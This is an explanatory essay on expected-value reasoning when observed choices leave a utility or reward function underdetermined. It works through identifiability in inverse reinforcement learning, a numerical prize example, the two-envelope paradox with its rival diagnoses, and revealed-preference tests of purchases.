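# Expected-value reasoning when observations do not settle a preference or reward function

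## What does it mean that observations do not settle a preference?

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. For each option, the chooser gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected value, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. For example, a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $50.

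Expected-value reasoning needs probabilities and numbers for how good each outcome is. These numbers can be as doubtful as the probabilities. An economist, a financial adviser or a machine can't observe them directly and has to infer them from a person's choices, which usually fit many different sets of numbers. Often this does no harm, because all the sets lead to the same next choice. Sometimes they lead to opposite choices, and then it is unclear how useful the calculation is.

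### Utility functions and reward functions

Money is a poor measure of how good an outcome is. Daniel Bernoulli's example of 1738, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, is a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot. The chances and the prizes are the same for both men, so the prizes must be worth different amounts to them. Decision theorists therefore work with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the probability-weighted average of those numbers ranks the options. That average is the option's expected utility:

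EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o, given act A) × U(o)

Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Contemporary theorists usually mean only that an outcome has more utility for someone if she prefers it. Her preferences cover gambles as well as sure outcomes.

The gambles matter because a ranking of sure outcomes does not always determine which option has the higher expected utility. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, next to stay dry carrying an umbrella, and least of all to get wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The ranking is the same in both cases,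 but the better choice changes because the utilities are spaced differently. The gaps between neighboring outcomes are equal in the first case, while in the second the upper gap is twice the lower one.

Utilities carry no information beyond their relative spacing. If someone multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds a constant b, the expected utility of each option becomes a × EU + b, since the probabilities sum to 1, and the options keep their order. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is unique up to such a transformation. So even a record of someone's preferences among all conceivable gambles would not determine the unit or the zero point.

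Researchers use reward functions to model decisions made in sequence. Skalse and Abate (2024) set out the standard version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in some state takes an action and moves, with certain probabilities, to a next state, and the reward function assigns a number to that transition. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so at a rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 8.1. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an observed policy to a reward function that would explain it. Economists who infer utilities from choices do much the same thing, and they meet the same obstacle, which is that the observations do not settle the answer.

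### Three sources of underdetermination

A function is underdetermined when at least one other function fits all the observations equally well. Every function that fits is a candidate function. Machine-learning researchers call this partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as several rewards being equally plausible given the feedback. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a learner uses someone's choices to infer a function that differs from the one in her mind, although both generate the same preferences. Whether such a difference matters depends on its source.

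Observations may leave only the unit and zero point of a reward function unsettled. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second, and the two agents have the same best policies in every environment. Amin and Singh liken the difference to counting in dollars or in cents and call it superficial. They are right as long as only one function is being considered. An analyst can pick any two outcomes that the person does not value equally, give the preferred one the higher number, and measure everything else against them. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026), which designs questions for automated financial advisers,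 gives the lowest outcome 0 and the highest 1. The choice of scale does matter when someone averages two candidate functions, because the result depends on how their units compare.

A more serious problem is that choices pin down a function only at the outcomes they involve. To value anything else, the analyst has to assume a functional form, such as linear, logarithmic or levelling off, and extrapolate from the data. The assumed form can decide the answer. The St Petersburg game is an early example. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and receives 1 crown if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, doubling each time. The expected value in crowns is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician who wrote about the game in 1728, held that 100 million gives more pleasure than 10 million but less than ten times as much. Two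 functions that he tried, according to a Utah State University account of the puzzle, both fit this remark but give the game different values. In one, all sums above 2^24 crowns (about 16.8 million) count the same, and the game is worth 13 crowns. In the other, value grows with the square root of the sum, and the game is worth about 2.9 crowns.

The same gap exists for preferences that don't involve money. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never been in a situation where he could show it. He calls the task of predicting such attitudes the value generalisation problem, and he thinks it is easier than it looks because people value most things for the sake of other things. If we know that a stranger cares about his own health, we can infer that he wouldn't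 want a scorpion in his bedroom either. This seems right for the direction of a preference, but its size is harder to infer. To work out how much someone values a vaccination, we need to know how bad the illness would be for her and how much she thinks the vaccine lowers the risk.

More observations can help if they are the right kind. Chen and colleagues start with an "ambiguity set" of all the increasing, risk-averse utility functions that fit the answers so far, then ask about the outcome where those functions differ most. They warn against fitting one smooth curve to a few known points and ignoring other plausible curves nearby. Amin and Singh apply a similar idea to reward functions. A policy may be optimal under two reward functions in one environment, but if the two favor different policies in another, an observer who can choose further environments can tell them apart.

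The remaining difficulty is that an observer who infers preferences from behaviour must assume something about how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. In the simplest model, people always take the best action available. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human beings will ever be free of error, and a different model can lead the observer to infer a very different preference. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, to use an example from de Font-Reaulx, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can.

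*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives a subtler example. After six heads in a row, a person asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. If she believes that a run of one result makes the other more likely, she is choosing the better chance of blueberries, so she prefers them. If she just likes to bet on a change, her choices reveal nothing about which berries she prefers.

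Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without any assumption about how a person plans, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For example, someone who competently pursues a goal acts just like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards. Watching the person in more situations does not help, so this problem is worse than a shortage of data. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not solve it either. The theorem establishes that a person who obeys its axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but critics reply that the same person can also be represented as having different beliefs and failing to maximise it.

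Köszegi and Rabin are much less worried, although they agree that behaviour cannot test all the assumptions an observer needs. They point out that even the standard theory assumes people rank outcomes the same way whether or not they have a choice. Without that assumption, someone who always picks cake over a painful death might still be happiest getting the death without being given a choice. Köszegi and Rabin's answer is to make reasonable assumptions and proceed. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Armstrong and Mindermann also think that simple assumptions about people could be enough, but they deny that observation or a preference for simple explanations could supply those assumptions.

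### The prize example

A numerical example combines these difficulties. Someone is indifferent between 1 unit for sure and a 50% chance of 4 units. She must now choose between 4 units for sure and a 50% chance of 100. If she loses either gamble, she gets nothing. The units could be thousands of dollars or anything else she would rather have more of.

If she maximises expected utility and takes the stated chances at face value, her indifference means that u(1) = 0.5 × u(4) + 0.5 × u(0). We can choose the zero point and unit of the utility scale, so let u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, which gives u(4) = 2. From her indifference, we can infer only that four units are worth twice as much to her as one.

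Two ordinary functional forms fit the data. One is the square root of x. The other, A × (1 − b^x), levels off towards a ceiling, and economists often use it for its convenience. To fit the data, it must satisfy A × (1 − b) = 1 and A × (1 − b^4) = 2. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 + b + b² + b³ = 2, so b is about 0.5437 and A about 2.1915. With these values, no prize, however large, is worth more than 2.1915.

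| Candidate function | u(0) | u(1) | u(4) | u(100) | 4 for sure | 50% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2.1915 × (1 − 0.5437^x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 1.10 |

She should gamble if her utility follows the square root function, where the expected utilities are 5 for the gamble and 2 for keeping the 4 units, but she should keep them if it follows the levelling-off function, where the gamble's expected utility is only 1.10. The gamble is better exactly when u(100) is greater than 4, and the evidence is far from settling whether it is. Since she prefers more to less, u(100) must be above 2. If she is also risk-averse throughout, her utility cannot rise faster beyond 4 units than the third of a point per unit it rose between 1 and 4, so u(100) can be any value above 2 and up to 34.

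Further choices among gambles over 0, 1 and 4 units would not distinguish the two functions, however many she made. Both give any such gamble the same expected utility, which is the probability of 1 unit plus twice the probability of 4. For instance, a 60% chance of 4 units has an expected utility of 1.2 under either function, compared with 1 for a sure unit, so both predict that she would take the gamble.

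Offering her a choice between 2 units for sure and an even chance of 1 or 4 units would distinguish these two formulas. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 under both, while 2 units have a utility of 1.41 under the square root and 1.54 under the levelling-off function, so the gamble is better under the first and worse under the second. If she takes the gamble, the levelling-off formula is ruled out, but a function that follows the square root up to 4 units and hardly rises after that would still fit all her choices, and keeping the 4 units would still have the higher expected utility. Without an assumption about the function's shape, only a choice involving much larger prizes gives evidence about u(100). One could ask what chance of 100 units she finds exactly as good as 4 for sure, which would be 20% under the square root and about 91% under the levelling-off function. But answering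 that question requires her to make very nearly the decision that the calculation was supposed to guide.

Even u(4) = 2 depends on the assumption about how she chooses. Someone who values each unit equally, but treats a stated 50% chance as 25%, would also be indifferent between 1 unit and a 50% chance of 4. Her utility would be 4 for 4 units and 100 for 100 units. The prize example assumes that she weighs the chances correctly, so the two candidates disagree only because they extend the same three values differently.

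Now suppose an adviser has to choose for her and cannot ask her anything more. The observations support both functions equally, but the two functions lead to opposite choices. The adviser has some credence, or degree of belief, in each function, perhaps one half, and could use these credences to average the two results and act on the average. What does an expected-value calculation justify in such a case?

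## Why does an expected-value calculation seem to favour switching envelopes?

The adviser in the prize example has to average two utility functions, each with its own unit. A careless choice of unit can make an average misleading even when there is only one utility function and nobody disputes it. The two-envelope problem is the best-known illustration.

A player has two sealed envelopes in front of her. She knows that both contain money and that one contains twice as much as the other. She picks one at random and, before opening it, may exchange it for the other. Call the amount in her envelope x. The other envelope contains either 2x or x/2, and because she picked at random, each seems to have a chance of one half. Its expected value would then be

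½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 1.25x

She has the same information about both envelopes, so she can have no reason to prefer either. Yet the calculation seems to show that switching raises her expected amount by a quarter. After switching, she could call the amount in her new envelope y and use the same argument to switch back, and so on for ever.

Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, traces the puzzle to a story by the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik about two men who argue over whose necktie is cheaper. They agree that the owner of the more expensive tie must give it to the other. Each man thinks he is as likely to win as to lose, and that if he wins, he will gain a more expensive tie than the one he risks losing, so each thinks the bet favours him. Hoffmann (2022), in *Rationality applied*, counts at least 150 papers since then on the envelope version.

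Nobody thinks the player should keep switching, but people disagree about which step of the argument fails. *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (Schwitzgebel and Dever, 2004) gives an example in which the same step is sound. Someone has a single sealed envelope and may bet its contents on a fair coin, which doubles them on heads and halves them on tails. If the envelope contains X, the bet is worth 1.25X, and she should take it if she wants as much money as possible on average. A diagnosis has to explain why the same formula works for the coin and fails for the envelopes.

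### When both envelopes are closed

In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, the philosopher Lennart Ackermans (2025) separates several arguments that people may have in mind when they write down the formula. In the one Ackermans calls the naive argument, x is the amount actually in the player's envelope, but the arguer also treats it as that envelope's expected value. These are different numbers. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, the player's envelope contains one of those sums, but the expected value of each envelope is $75. Whatever she believes about the sums, she has the same evidence about both envelopes, so their expected values must be equal. If one envelope's expected value is x, the other's is also x, not 1.25x.

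A more careful version of the argument uses x, the amount in the player's envelope, as a unit of measurement. Her envelope always contains one x, while the other contains two or a half, which is 1.25 on average. Ackermans calls this the ratio argument. If A is the amount in her envelope and B the amount in the other, the average of B/A is indeed 1.25. But the average of A/B is also 1.25, so a high average ratio cannot be a reason to switch. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, x is $50 when she holds the smaller sum and $100 when she holds the larger. Switching either gains her one unit of $50 or loses her half a unit of $100, so the possible gain and loss are both $50.

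Vázquez (2012), in *The two envelopes probability paradox*, describes a game in which averaging the ratios would be correct. A computer offers a player two hidden options, one worth twice the other. After she chooses, the computer resets her option to $10 and the other to $20 if it was originally larger, or $5 if it was smaller. Switching now gives her $12.50 on average, so she should switch. Someone who averages the ratios in the original puzzle is calculating as if a computer had reset the amounts in this way.

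A unit that varies isn't always a mistake. The player could measure both envelopes as shares of the total, without knowing what the total is. With $50 and $100 in the envelopes, the possible measurements are these:

| Quantity | She holds $50 | She holds $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other envelope, in dollars | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Other envelope ÷ her envelope | 2 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Her envelope ÷ total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
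| Other envelope ÷ total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Ackermans gives a condition that guarantees a unit is safe, which he calls ratio commensurability. Let Z be the unit, so that the options measured in it are A/Z and B/Z. The unit is safe if we can divide the possibilities into finitely many cases such that:

- within each case, A/Z and B/Z are fixed numbers; and
- the expected value of Z is the same number z in every case, and z is not zero.

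To prove this, suppose A/Z equals a₁ throughout some case. Then A equals a₁ × Z in that case, and its expected value there is a₁ × z. Because z is the same in every case, averaging over the cases gives E[A] = z × E[A/Z]. Similarly, E[B] = z × E[B/Z]. If z is positive, as it is for sums of money, the option with the higher expected value in the new unit also has the higher expected value in dollars.

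We can test the total by comparing the case where the player holds the smaller sum with the case where she holds the larger. Let m be the expected value of the smaller sum, which we assume is finite. Because she picked at random, knowing which envelope she holds would give her no information about how much money the two contain together, so m is the same in both cases. The total is three times the smaller sum, so its expected value is 3m in both cases and the total passes the test.

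The calculation requires A, the amount in her own envelope, to have the same expected value in every case. It doesn't, because its expected value is m if she holds the smaller sum and 2m if she holds the larger. Dividing the possibilities differently would not help. B/A has to be fixed within each case, so no case can include both possibilities where she holds the smaller sum and possibilities where she holds the larger. If A had the same expected value in all the finer cases, it would therefore have the same expected value in the original two, which it does not.

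Schwitzgebel and Dever had already proposed much the same test. They require the variable to have the same expected value in every case. Their coin bet meets this requirement because the envelope's contents don't depend on how the coin lands. They also show that the error can arise with only one envelope. Suppose an envelope contains $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal chances, and whoever opens it receives double the contents if it holds $1 or $2, and the contents otherwise. Calling the contents X, we might value this at ½ × 2X + ½ × X = 1.5X, which is $3.75 because X averages $2.50. The true figure is $3.25. The calculation is too high because it treats X as having the same average in both cases, when only the smaller sums are doubled.

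Schwitzgebel and Dever's second requirement is that the payoff within each case be a linear function of the variable. Suppose an envelope contains $10 if a coin lands heads, and $0 or $20 with equal chances if it lands tails. One bet pays the contents on heads and their square on tails, and another does the reverse. The first bet is worth $105 and the second $55, but replacing the contents with their average, which is $10 in both cases, values both bets at $55. So even with a safe unit of money, we cannot replace an uncertain sum with its average when utility is not proportional to money.

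The philosopher Anna Mahtani revived the debate with her book *The Objects of Credence*. She argues more broadly that someone's confidence about a thing can depend on how they describe it. *Precis of The Objects of Credence* gives the example of someone who may be confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubt that Eric Blair is, although they are the same man. For the envelopes, Mahtani requires a description of each outcome whose expected value is the same under every event in the decision table, and "the amount in my envelope" does not meet this requirement.

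Ackermans thinks her rule has the right aim but two defects. First, whether a description passes depends on how one divides the table into events, and a table with only one event always passes. Second, the rule permits the ratio argument when the expected values under both events are infinite, because it treats them as equal. His own condition avoids the second defect by requiring z to be finite.

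Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, worries that banning such descriptions would be too restrictive, and would instead evaluate each one in the possible situation where the player uses it. "The envelope I actually have" is then worth a if the player holds the smaller sum, a, and 2a if she holds the larger, so both envelopes have an expected value of 1.5a. In reply, Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, doubts that the player is unsure what the phrase refers to. On her view, it refers to the envelope in the player's hand, and the player can know which envelope that is without knowing its value, just as she could without knowing its weight. Mahtani seems right about this, but the calculation does not depend on the disagreement. Both philosophers reject the 1.25x table because it treats a sum that differs between the two cases as the same.

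One could keep the unit constant by letting x be the actual amount in the player's envelope and considering only the possibilities that the other envelope contains 2x or x/2. Ackermans accepts that the other envelope's expected value in this model is 1.25x. He objects that the model leaves out the player's uncertainty about x, which matters because how much she can expect to gain or lose depends on how much she already has.

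An example from de Canson, in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, makes this visible. Suppose that the envelopes contain 1 and 2, 2 and 4, or 4 and 8, with equal chances:

| Amount in her envelope | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding it | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Average amount in the other | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average gain from switching | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | −4 |

If she holds 2 or 4, the other envelope really is worth 1.25 times as much on average. She can expect to gain by switching at all four amounts except 8, and she holds one of those three amounts five times in six. The small model leaves out the loss at 8, which exactly cancels those gains on average.

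The puzzle does not need probabilities. The logician Raymond Smullyan argued that if the player's envelope holds x, she gains x if she gains by switching and loses x/2 if she loses, so she stands to gain more than she would lose. But he also argued that the gain and the loss must be equal, since both are the difference between the two sums. The second argument is right. The first uses x for the smaller sum when she gains and for the larger sum when she loses. Langtry (2004), in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox*, built another version without probabilities on the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

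Gill thinks that philosophers have made too much of a bad calculation, and says that those who tackle the puzzle without elementary probability are "largely wasting their own time". There are two sound ways to calculate the other envelope's expected value. The first takes what it contains on average if hers is the smaller (2m) and if hers is the larger (m), and gives each a weight of one half, which makes 1.5m. The second fixes the amount in her envelope at a, so that the other contains 2a or a/2, and weights these by their probabilities given a, which need not be one half. The 1.25x argument combines the amounts from the second method with the probabilities from the first. Nobody can tell which method the arguer intended, so Gill sees no single mistake to find.

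As Gill says, elementary probability gives the answer, but people still need to know which shortcuts are safe, because they routinely calculate in units whose worth they are unsure of. Ackermans gives the example of money, whose utility to a person may be uncertain. The same fault appears outside the envelope problem in the two-elephants case, which comes up when people average rival utility functions.

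### When the player has seen one amount

Now suppose the player opens her envelope and finds x. The unit is no longer a problem, because x is a definite sum. The expected value of switching now depends on how likely the other envelope is to contain 2x. Before she looked, she had an even chance of holding the smaller sum. Whether that chance is still even after she sees x depends on her prior, the probabilities she gave to the possible sums beforehand.

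No prior makes the chance that the other envelope holds double equal to one half for every amount. Gill proves this by noting that her envelope contains more on average when it holds the larger sum than when it holds the smaller, so the amount must carry some information about which sum it is. If the averages are infinite, he first replaces each amount by its arctangent, which preserves the order and never exceeds about 1.57, so the new averages are finite. With real money, the chance clearly can't always be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* points out that the other envelope could not contain half as much if hers contained one cent, or double if hers contained more than half of all the money in the world.

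How much the prior matters is easy to see from a simple family of priors. Let the smaller sum be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let each be r times as likely as the one before, with r between 0 and 1. If the player finds an x greater than 1, this could have happened in two ways. Either the sums are x/2 and x and she picked the larger, or they are x and 2x and she picked the smaller. The second is r times as likely as the first, so

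chance that the other contains 2x = r/(1 + r)

expected value of the other = x × (2r + ½)/(1 + r)

If r is 2/3, a case the philosopher John Broome published in 1995, the other envelope has a 40% chance of containing 2x and an expected value of 1.1x. If r is 1/3, the chance is 25% and the expected value is 0.875x. A player who finds $64 should therefore switch under Broome's prior, where the other envelope's expected value is $70.40, and keep her envelope under the second prior, where it is $56. The two choices are equally good when r is 1/2. To get the original 1.25x, r would have to be 1, but then infinitely many sums would be equally likely and their probabilities could not add up to 1.

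The $64 in her hand hardly helps her decide between these priors, because it could turn up under either. Hoffmann, following the philosophers Graham Priest and Greg Restall, argues that for any prior that favours switching, there is an equally permissible one that favours keeping. If she finds $10, for example, she is certain to lose by switching under a prior that allows only the sums $5 and $10, and certain to gain under one that allows only $10 and $20. Both priors fit everything she has been told. Hoffmann thinks that telling her to use whatever prior she has gives up on the question of what it is rational to choose.

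His objection is strong when she knows nothing about how someone filled the envelopes. In practice she usually knows something, such as who is offering the money and how much they could afford. If she could watch the game many times, she could also estimate r from the sums that appeared. By contrast, the adviser in the prize example could watch any number of choices among gambles over 0, 1 and 4 units and still not learn how much 100 is worth.

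Even a prior with the right average can lead to the wrong decision if it has the wrong shape. Vázquez works out the opened-envelope case for several continuous priors. Suppose that the smaller sum averages $50 and the player finds $120. If the smaller sum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, she must be holding the larger sum, so the other envelope contains $60. If the smaller sum instead follows an exponential distribution, which makes higher sums less likely but never impossible, his formula gives the other envelope an expected value of about $128.

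There is also more than one way to express having no idea about the sums. One treats equal ranges of dollars as equally likely, so the smaller sum is as likely to be between $10 and $20 as between $20 and $30. Another treats equal proportional ranges as equally likely, so the smaller sum is as likely to be between $10 and $20 as between $20 and $40. Each version needs limits on the sums to be a proper probability distribution. Vázquez calculates that, away from those limits, the expected value of the other envelope is 1.5x in the first version and 1.25x in the second.

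An upper limit also matters if two people hold the envelopes and can trade only when both agree. In a version by the economist Barry Nalebuff, Ali's envelope contains at most $100, say, and a hidden coin flip decides whether Baba's contains double or half of Ali's. Each looks privately. If Baba finds more than $50, he knows that he has the larger sum and refuses to trade. If Ali finds more than $25, she knows that Baba would refuse if he had double, so he would agree only if he had half, and she should refuse too. The same reasoning then applies to Baba at lower sums and to Ali at still lower ones, until neither wants to trade whatever they find. Based on the coin flip alone, the expected value of Baba's envelope is 1.25 times the sum in Ali's, but his agreeing to trade would be evidence that he has the smaller sum.

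### When money and utility come apart

So far the player has wanted to maximise her expected winnings. Under Broome's prior, when she finds an amount x greater than 1, the other envelope has a 40% chance of containing double and a 60% chance of containing half. If her utility is proportional to money, the other envelope is worth 1.1x to her and she should switch. If her utility is the logarithm of the amount, doubling the amount raises her utility by log 2 and halving it lowers her utility by the same quantity. Switching then changes her expected utility by 0.4 × log 2 − 0.6 × log 2, which is negative, so she should keep her envelope. She values the other envelope as much as receiving about 0.87x for certain.

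The square root function from the prize example lies between these. The other envelope then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1.414 + 0.6 × 0.707, or about 0.99 times the utility of x, and she should just barely keep what she has. A slightly different prior would change her decision:

| Factor r | Chance of double | Expected money in the other | Linear utility | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
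| 1/3 | 25% | 0.875x | keep | keep | keep |
| 2/3 (Broome) | 40% | 1.1x | switch | keep | keep |
| 3/4 | 43% | 1.14x | switch | switch | keep |

More generally, if utility is x^p for some positive p, she should switch when 2^p × r is greater than 1. With logarithmic utility, she should keep at every amount above the smallest, whatever r is.

The answer also depends on what the logarithm applies to. Suppose she already owns $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. Under Broome's prior, she should then switch if she finds $512 or less and keep her envelope if she finds $1,024 or more. Small sums barely change her wealth, so her utility is almost linear in them.

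Hoffmann reports Broome's point that a sufficiently risk-averse player would refuse to trade. Hoffmann sets it aside because the standard puzzle stipulates that the player wants to maximise money. That is fair for the puzzle, but outside it the player's goal isn't given, and we have to infer the utility function from choices. A financial adviser who knew that Broome's prior was exactly right would still need to know whether the client's utility was closer to linear or logarithmic.

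While both envelopes are closed, each has an expected utility of ½u(a) + ½u(2a), where a and 2a are the sums inside. This holds for any utility function u and any prior over the sums, so the player can be confident that she has no reason to prefer either envelope, even if she knows very little about the sums or her own preferences.

### Why "switch whatever you see" does not mean "switch unseen"

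Broome's prior seems to undermine this conclusion for a player whose utility is linear. If she found 1, the other envelope would contain 2, and if she found any other amount, the other envelope would have an expected value of 1.1 times that amount. She should switch whatever she finds, so it seems that she could switch without looking. The puzzle therefore arises again, even with a proper prior and no varying unit. Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, hold that everybody agrees on the cases with an upper limit, and that the real paradox lies in unlimited cases like this one. The recent exchanges between Mahtani, Fusco and Ackermans suggest that people agree more on the answer in the limited cases than on its explanation.

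Under Broome's prior, the smaller sum is 2^n with probability (1/3) × (2/3)^n. Each possible sum is twice the previous one and two-thirds as likely, so it contributes 4/3 as much to the expected value. The expected value of each envelope is therefore infinite. Ackermans proves that this is true of any prior under which every seen amount favours switching, which in the family above means every r greater than 1/2. Gill explains that if the expected values were finite, averaging over all the amounts she might see would make the other envelope worth more than hers, which is impossible because the two are alike.

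The averaging does not work when both envelopes have infinite expected value. Neither envelope is then worth more than the other, and the expected gain from switching is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the failed assumption as conglomerability, the principle that an option with the higher expected utility given every possible outcome also has the higher expected utility overall.

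We can see why the argument for switching fails by grouping the possibilities by the pair of sums in the envelopes. If the sums are 4 and 8, the chooser is as likely to gain 4 by switching as to lose 4, so her expected gain is zero, and the same is true of every other pair. If we instead group the possibilities by the amount in her envelope, switching looks better whatever that amount is. A principle that let us conclude from this second grouping that she should switch would also let us conclude from the first that switching makes no difference.

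Suppose Broome's prior had an upper limit, so that the smaller sum is at most 512 and the probabilities otherwise keep the same proportions. If the player finds 1,024, she must have the larger sum, and switching costs her 512. This happens about once in 227 games, for an average loss of 2.26 per game. Her average gain per game from switching at all the other amounts is also 2.26, so the two cancel. With a higher limit, the largest possible amount would be rarer and the loss from switching at it larger, but the average loss would still equal the average gain from the other amounts. Without a limit, there is no largest amount, and so no loss to cancel the gains.

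A player could still try to justify switching without looking by a different rule, such as averaging the expected gains she would calculate after looking, which are all positive. According to Ackermans, Clark and Shackel describe this version and reject it because the running total used to compute the average always includes a gain without the matching loss. Ackermans objects more directly that this average only predicts how much the player will want to switch once she has looked. If an envelope has infinite expected value, any finite sum she finds in it will be less than she expected, but that is no reason to prefer another envelope of the same kind.

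The philosopher Alan Hájek's rule forbids choosing an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other, unless this is true of both options. Ackermans thinks the rule requires switching here and counts that against the rule. The rule does seem to require switching if the player will open her original envelope whatever she does. But if she opens only the envelope she ends up with, she will regret either choice, so Hájek's exception applies and the rule does not require switching.

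Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility has an upper bound, which keeps expected utility finite. Gill considers this an easy way out. He points out that a bound too high for anyone to reach leaves the prior practically unchanged, and he concludes that expected values are no guide to action even in such finite cases. That conclusion is too strong for a player who has looked in her envelope. If she finds 64, the other envelope holds either 32 or 128, and over many such games she would do about 10% better by switching. Gill's warning applies to a player who has not looked, because her expected value depends largely on sums she will almost never see.

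### A gain that needs no prior

A player who has looked can do better than always keeping or always switching, even without a prior, by switching at random and less often the more money she finds. Let s(x) be the probability that she switches after finding x, so s(x) falls steadily as x rises. Call the smaller sum a and the larger 2a.

Half the time she finds a, switches with probability s(a) and gains a. The other half of the time she finds 2a, switches with probability s(2a) and loses a. Compared with always keeping, her average gain is

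½ × a × s(a) − ½ × a × s(2a) = ½a[s(a) − s(2a)]

This is positive because s(a) is greater than s(2a). If she switched with the same probability at every amount, the two terms would cancel and she would gain nothing.

Gill describes an equivalent method for a puzzle by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Someone writes two different numbers on slips of paper, and a player who sees one of them at random must guess whether it is the larger. She draws a number from a distribution that gives every interval a positive probability, and pretends that it is the number she cannot see. She is certain to guess right if it falls between the two written numbers and right half the time otherwise, so overall she is right more than half the time. In the envelope game, she would switch whenever the number she drew was higher than the amount she found, so she would be less likely to switch the more she found.

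The result does not depend on the utility function either. If the player prefers more money to less, her average gain in utility is ½[u(2a) − u(a)] × [s(a) − s(2a)], which is positive for linear, square-root and logarithmic utility. She can therefore recommend this strategy over always keeping the first envelope, even to people who disagree about both the prior and the value of money.

She cannot know how much she will gain, because that depends on a. Suppose that when she finds $x, she switches with probability 100/(100 + x). If the sums are $100 and $200, she switches half the time when she finds $100 and a third of the time when she finds $200, and gains $8.33 on average. If the sums are $1 and $2, she nearly always switches whichever she finds, and gains about half a cent on average.

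No choice of s avoids this. The differences s(1) − s(2), s(2) − s(4), s(4) − s(8) and so on add up to at most 1, because s starts at 1 at most and never falls below 0. So at most ten of these differences can be 0.1 or more, and she has to guess how large the amounts in the envelopes are in order to place those ten where they will be useful. She would also need such a guess to decide whether to pay a dollar for the chance to look and switch. With the same s, the dollar would be well worth paying if the envelopes contained $100 and $200, but not if they contained $1 and $2.

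## How much can choices reveal about the function behind them?

In the envelope game we know what the player wants and ask what she should do, but in the prize example the adviser has to infer what the client wants from her choices. Economists and computer scientists have proved how much of a utility or reward function an observer can recover from choices. Each result depends on an assumption about how the chooser behaves, and the weaker the assumption, the less the observer can recover.

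### What purchases reveal

Economists first studied this problem through shopping choices. Suppose a shopper has $6 to spend on each of two days. On the first day apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 4 apples and 1 loaf. On the second day apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 1 apple and 4 loaves. She could have bought 2 of each for $6 on either day, so if she always buys what she likes best, she likes both purchases at least as much as that basket. But each purchase would have cost $9 on the other day, more than she had, so we can't tell which of the two she prefers.

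In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which a finite list of purchases could come from someone who maximises a utility function and always wants more of something. We need a number U for each basket and a positive number λ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

U(basket s) ≤ U(basket t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s on day t − cost of basket t on day t)

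Here λ(t) is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her on day t. The condition implies that basket s can be better than basket t only if s would have cost more than t on day t. For the shopper above, both cost differences are $3, so any two values of U satisfy the condition if the λs are large enough. She would fail the test if she had spent her $6 on 3 loaves the first day and on 3 apples the second, because each day the other day's basket would have cost half as much as the one she bought.

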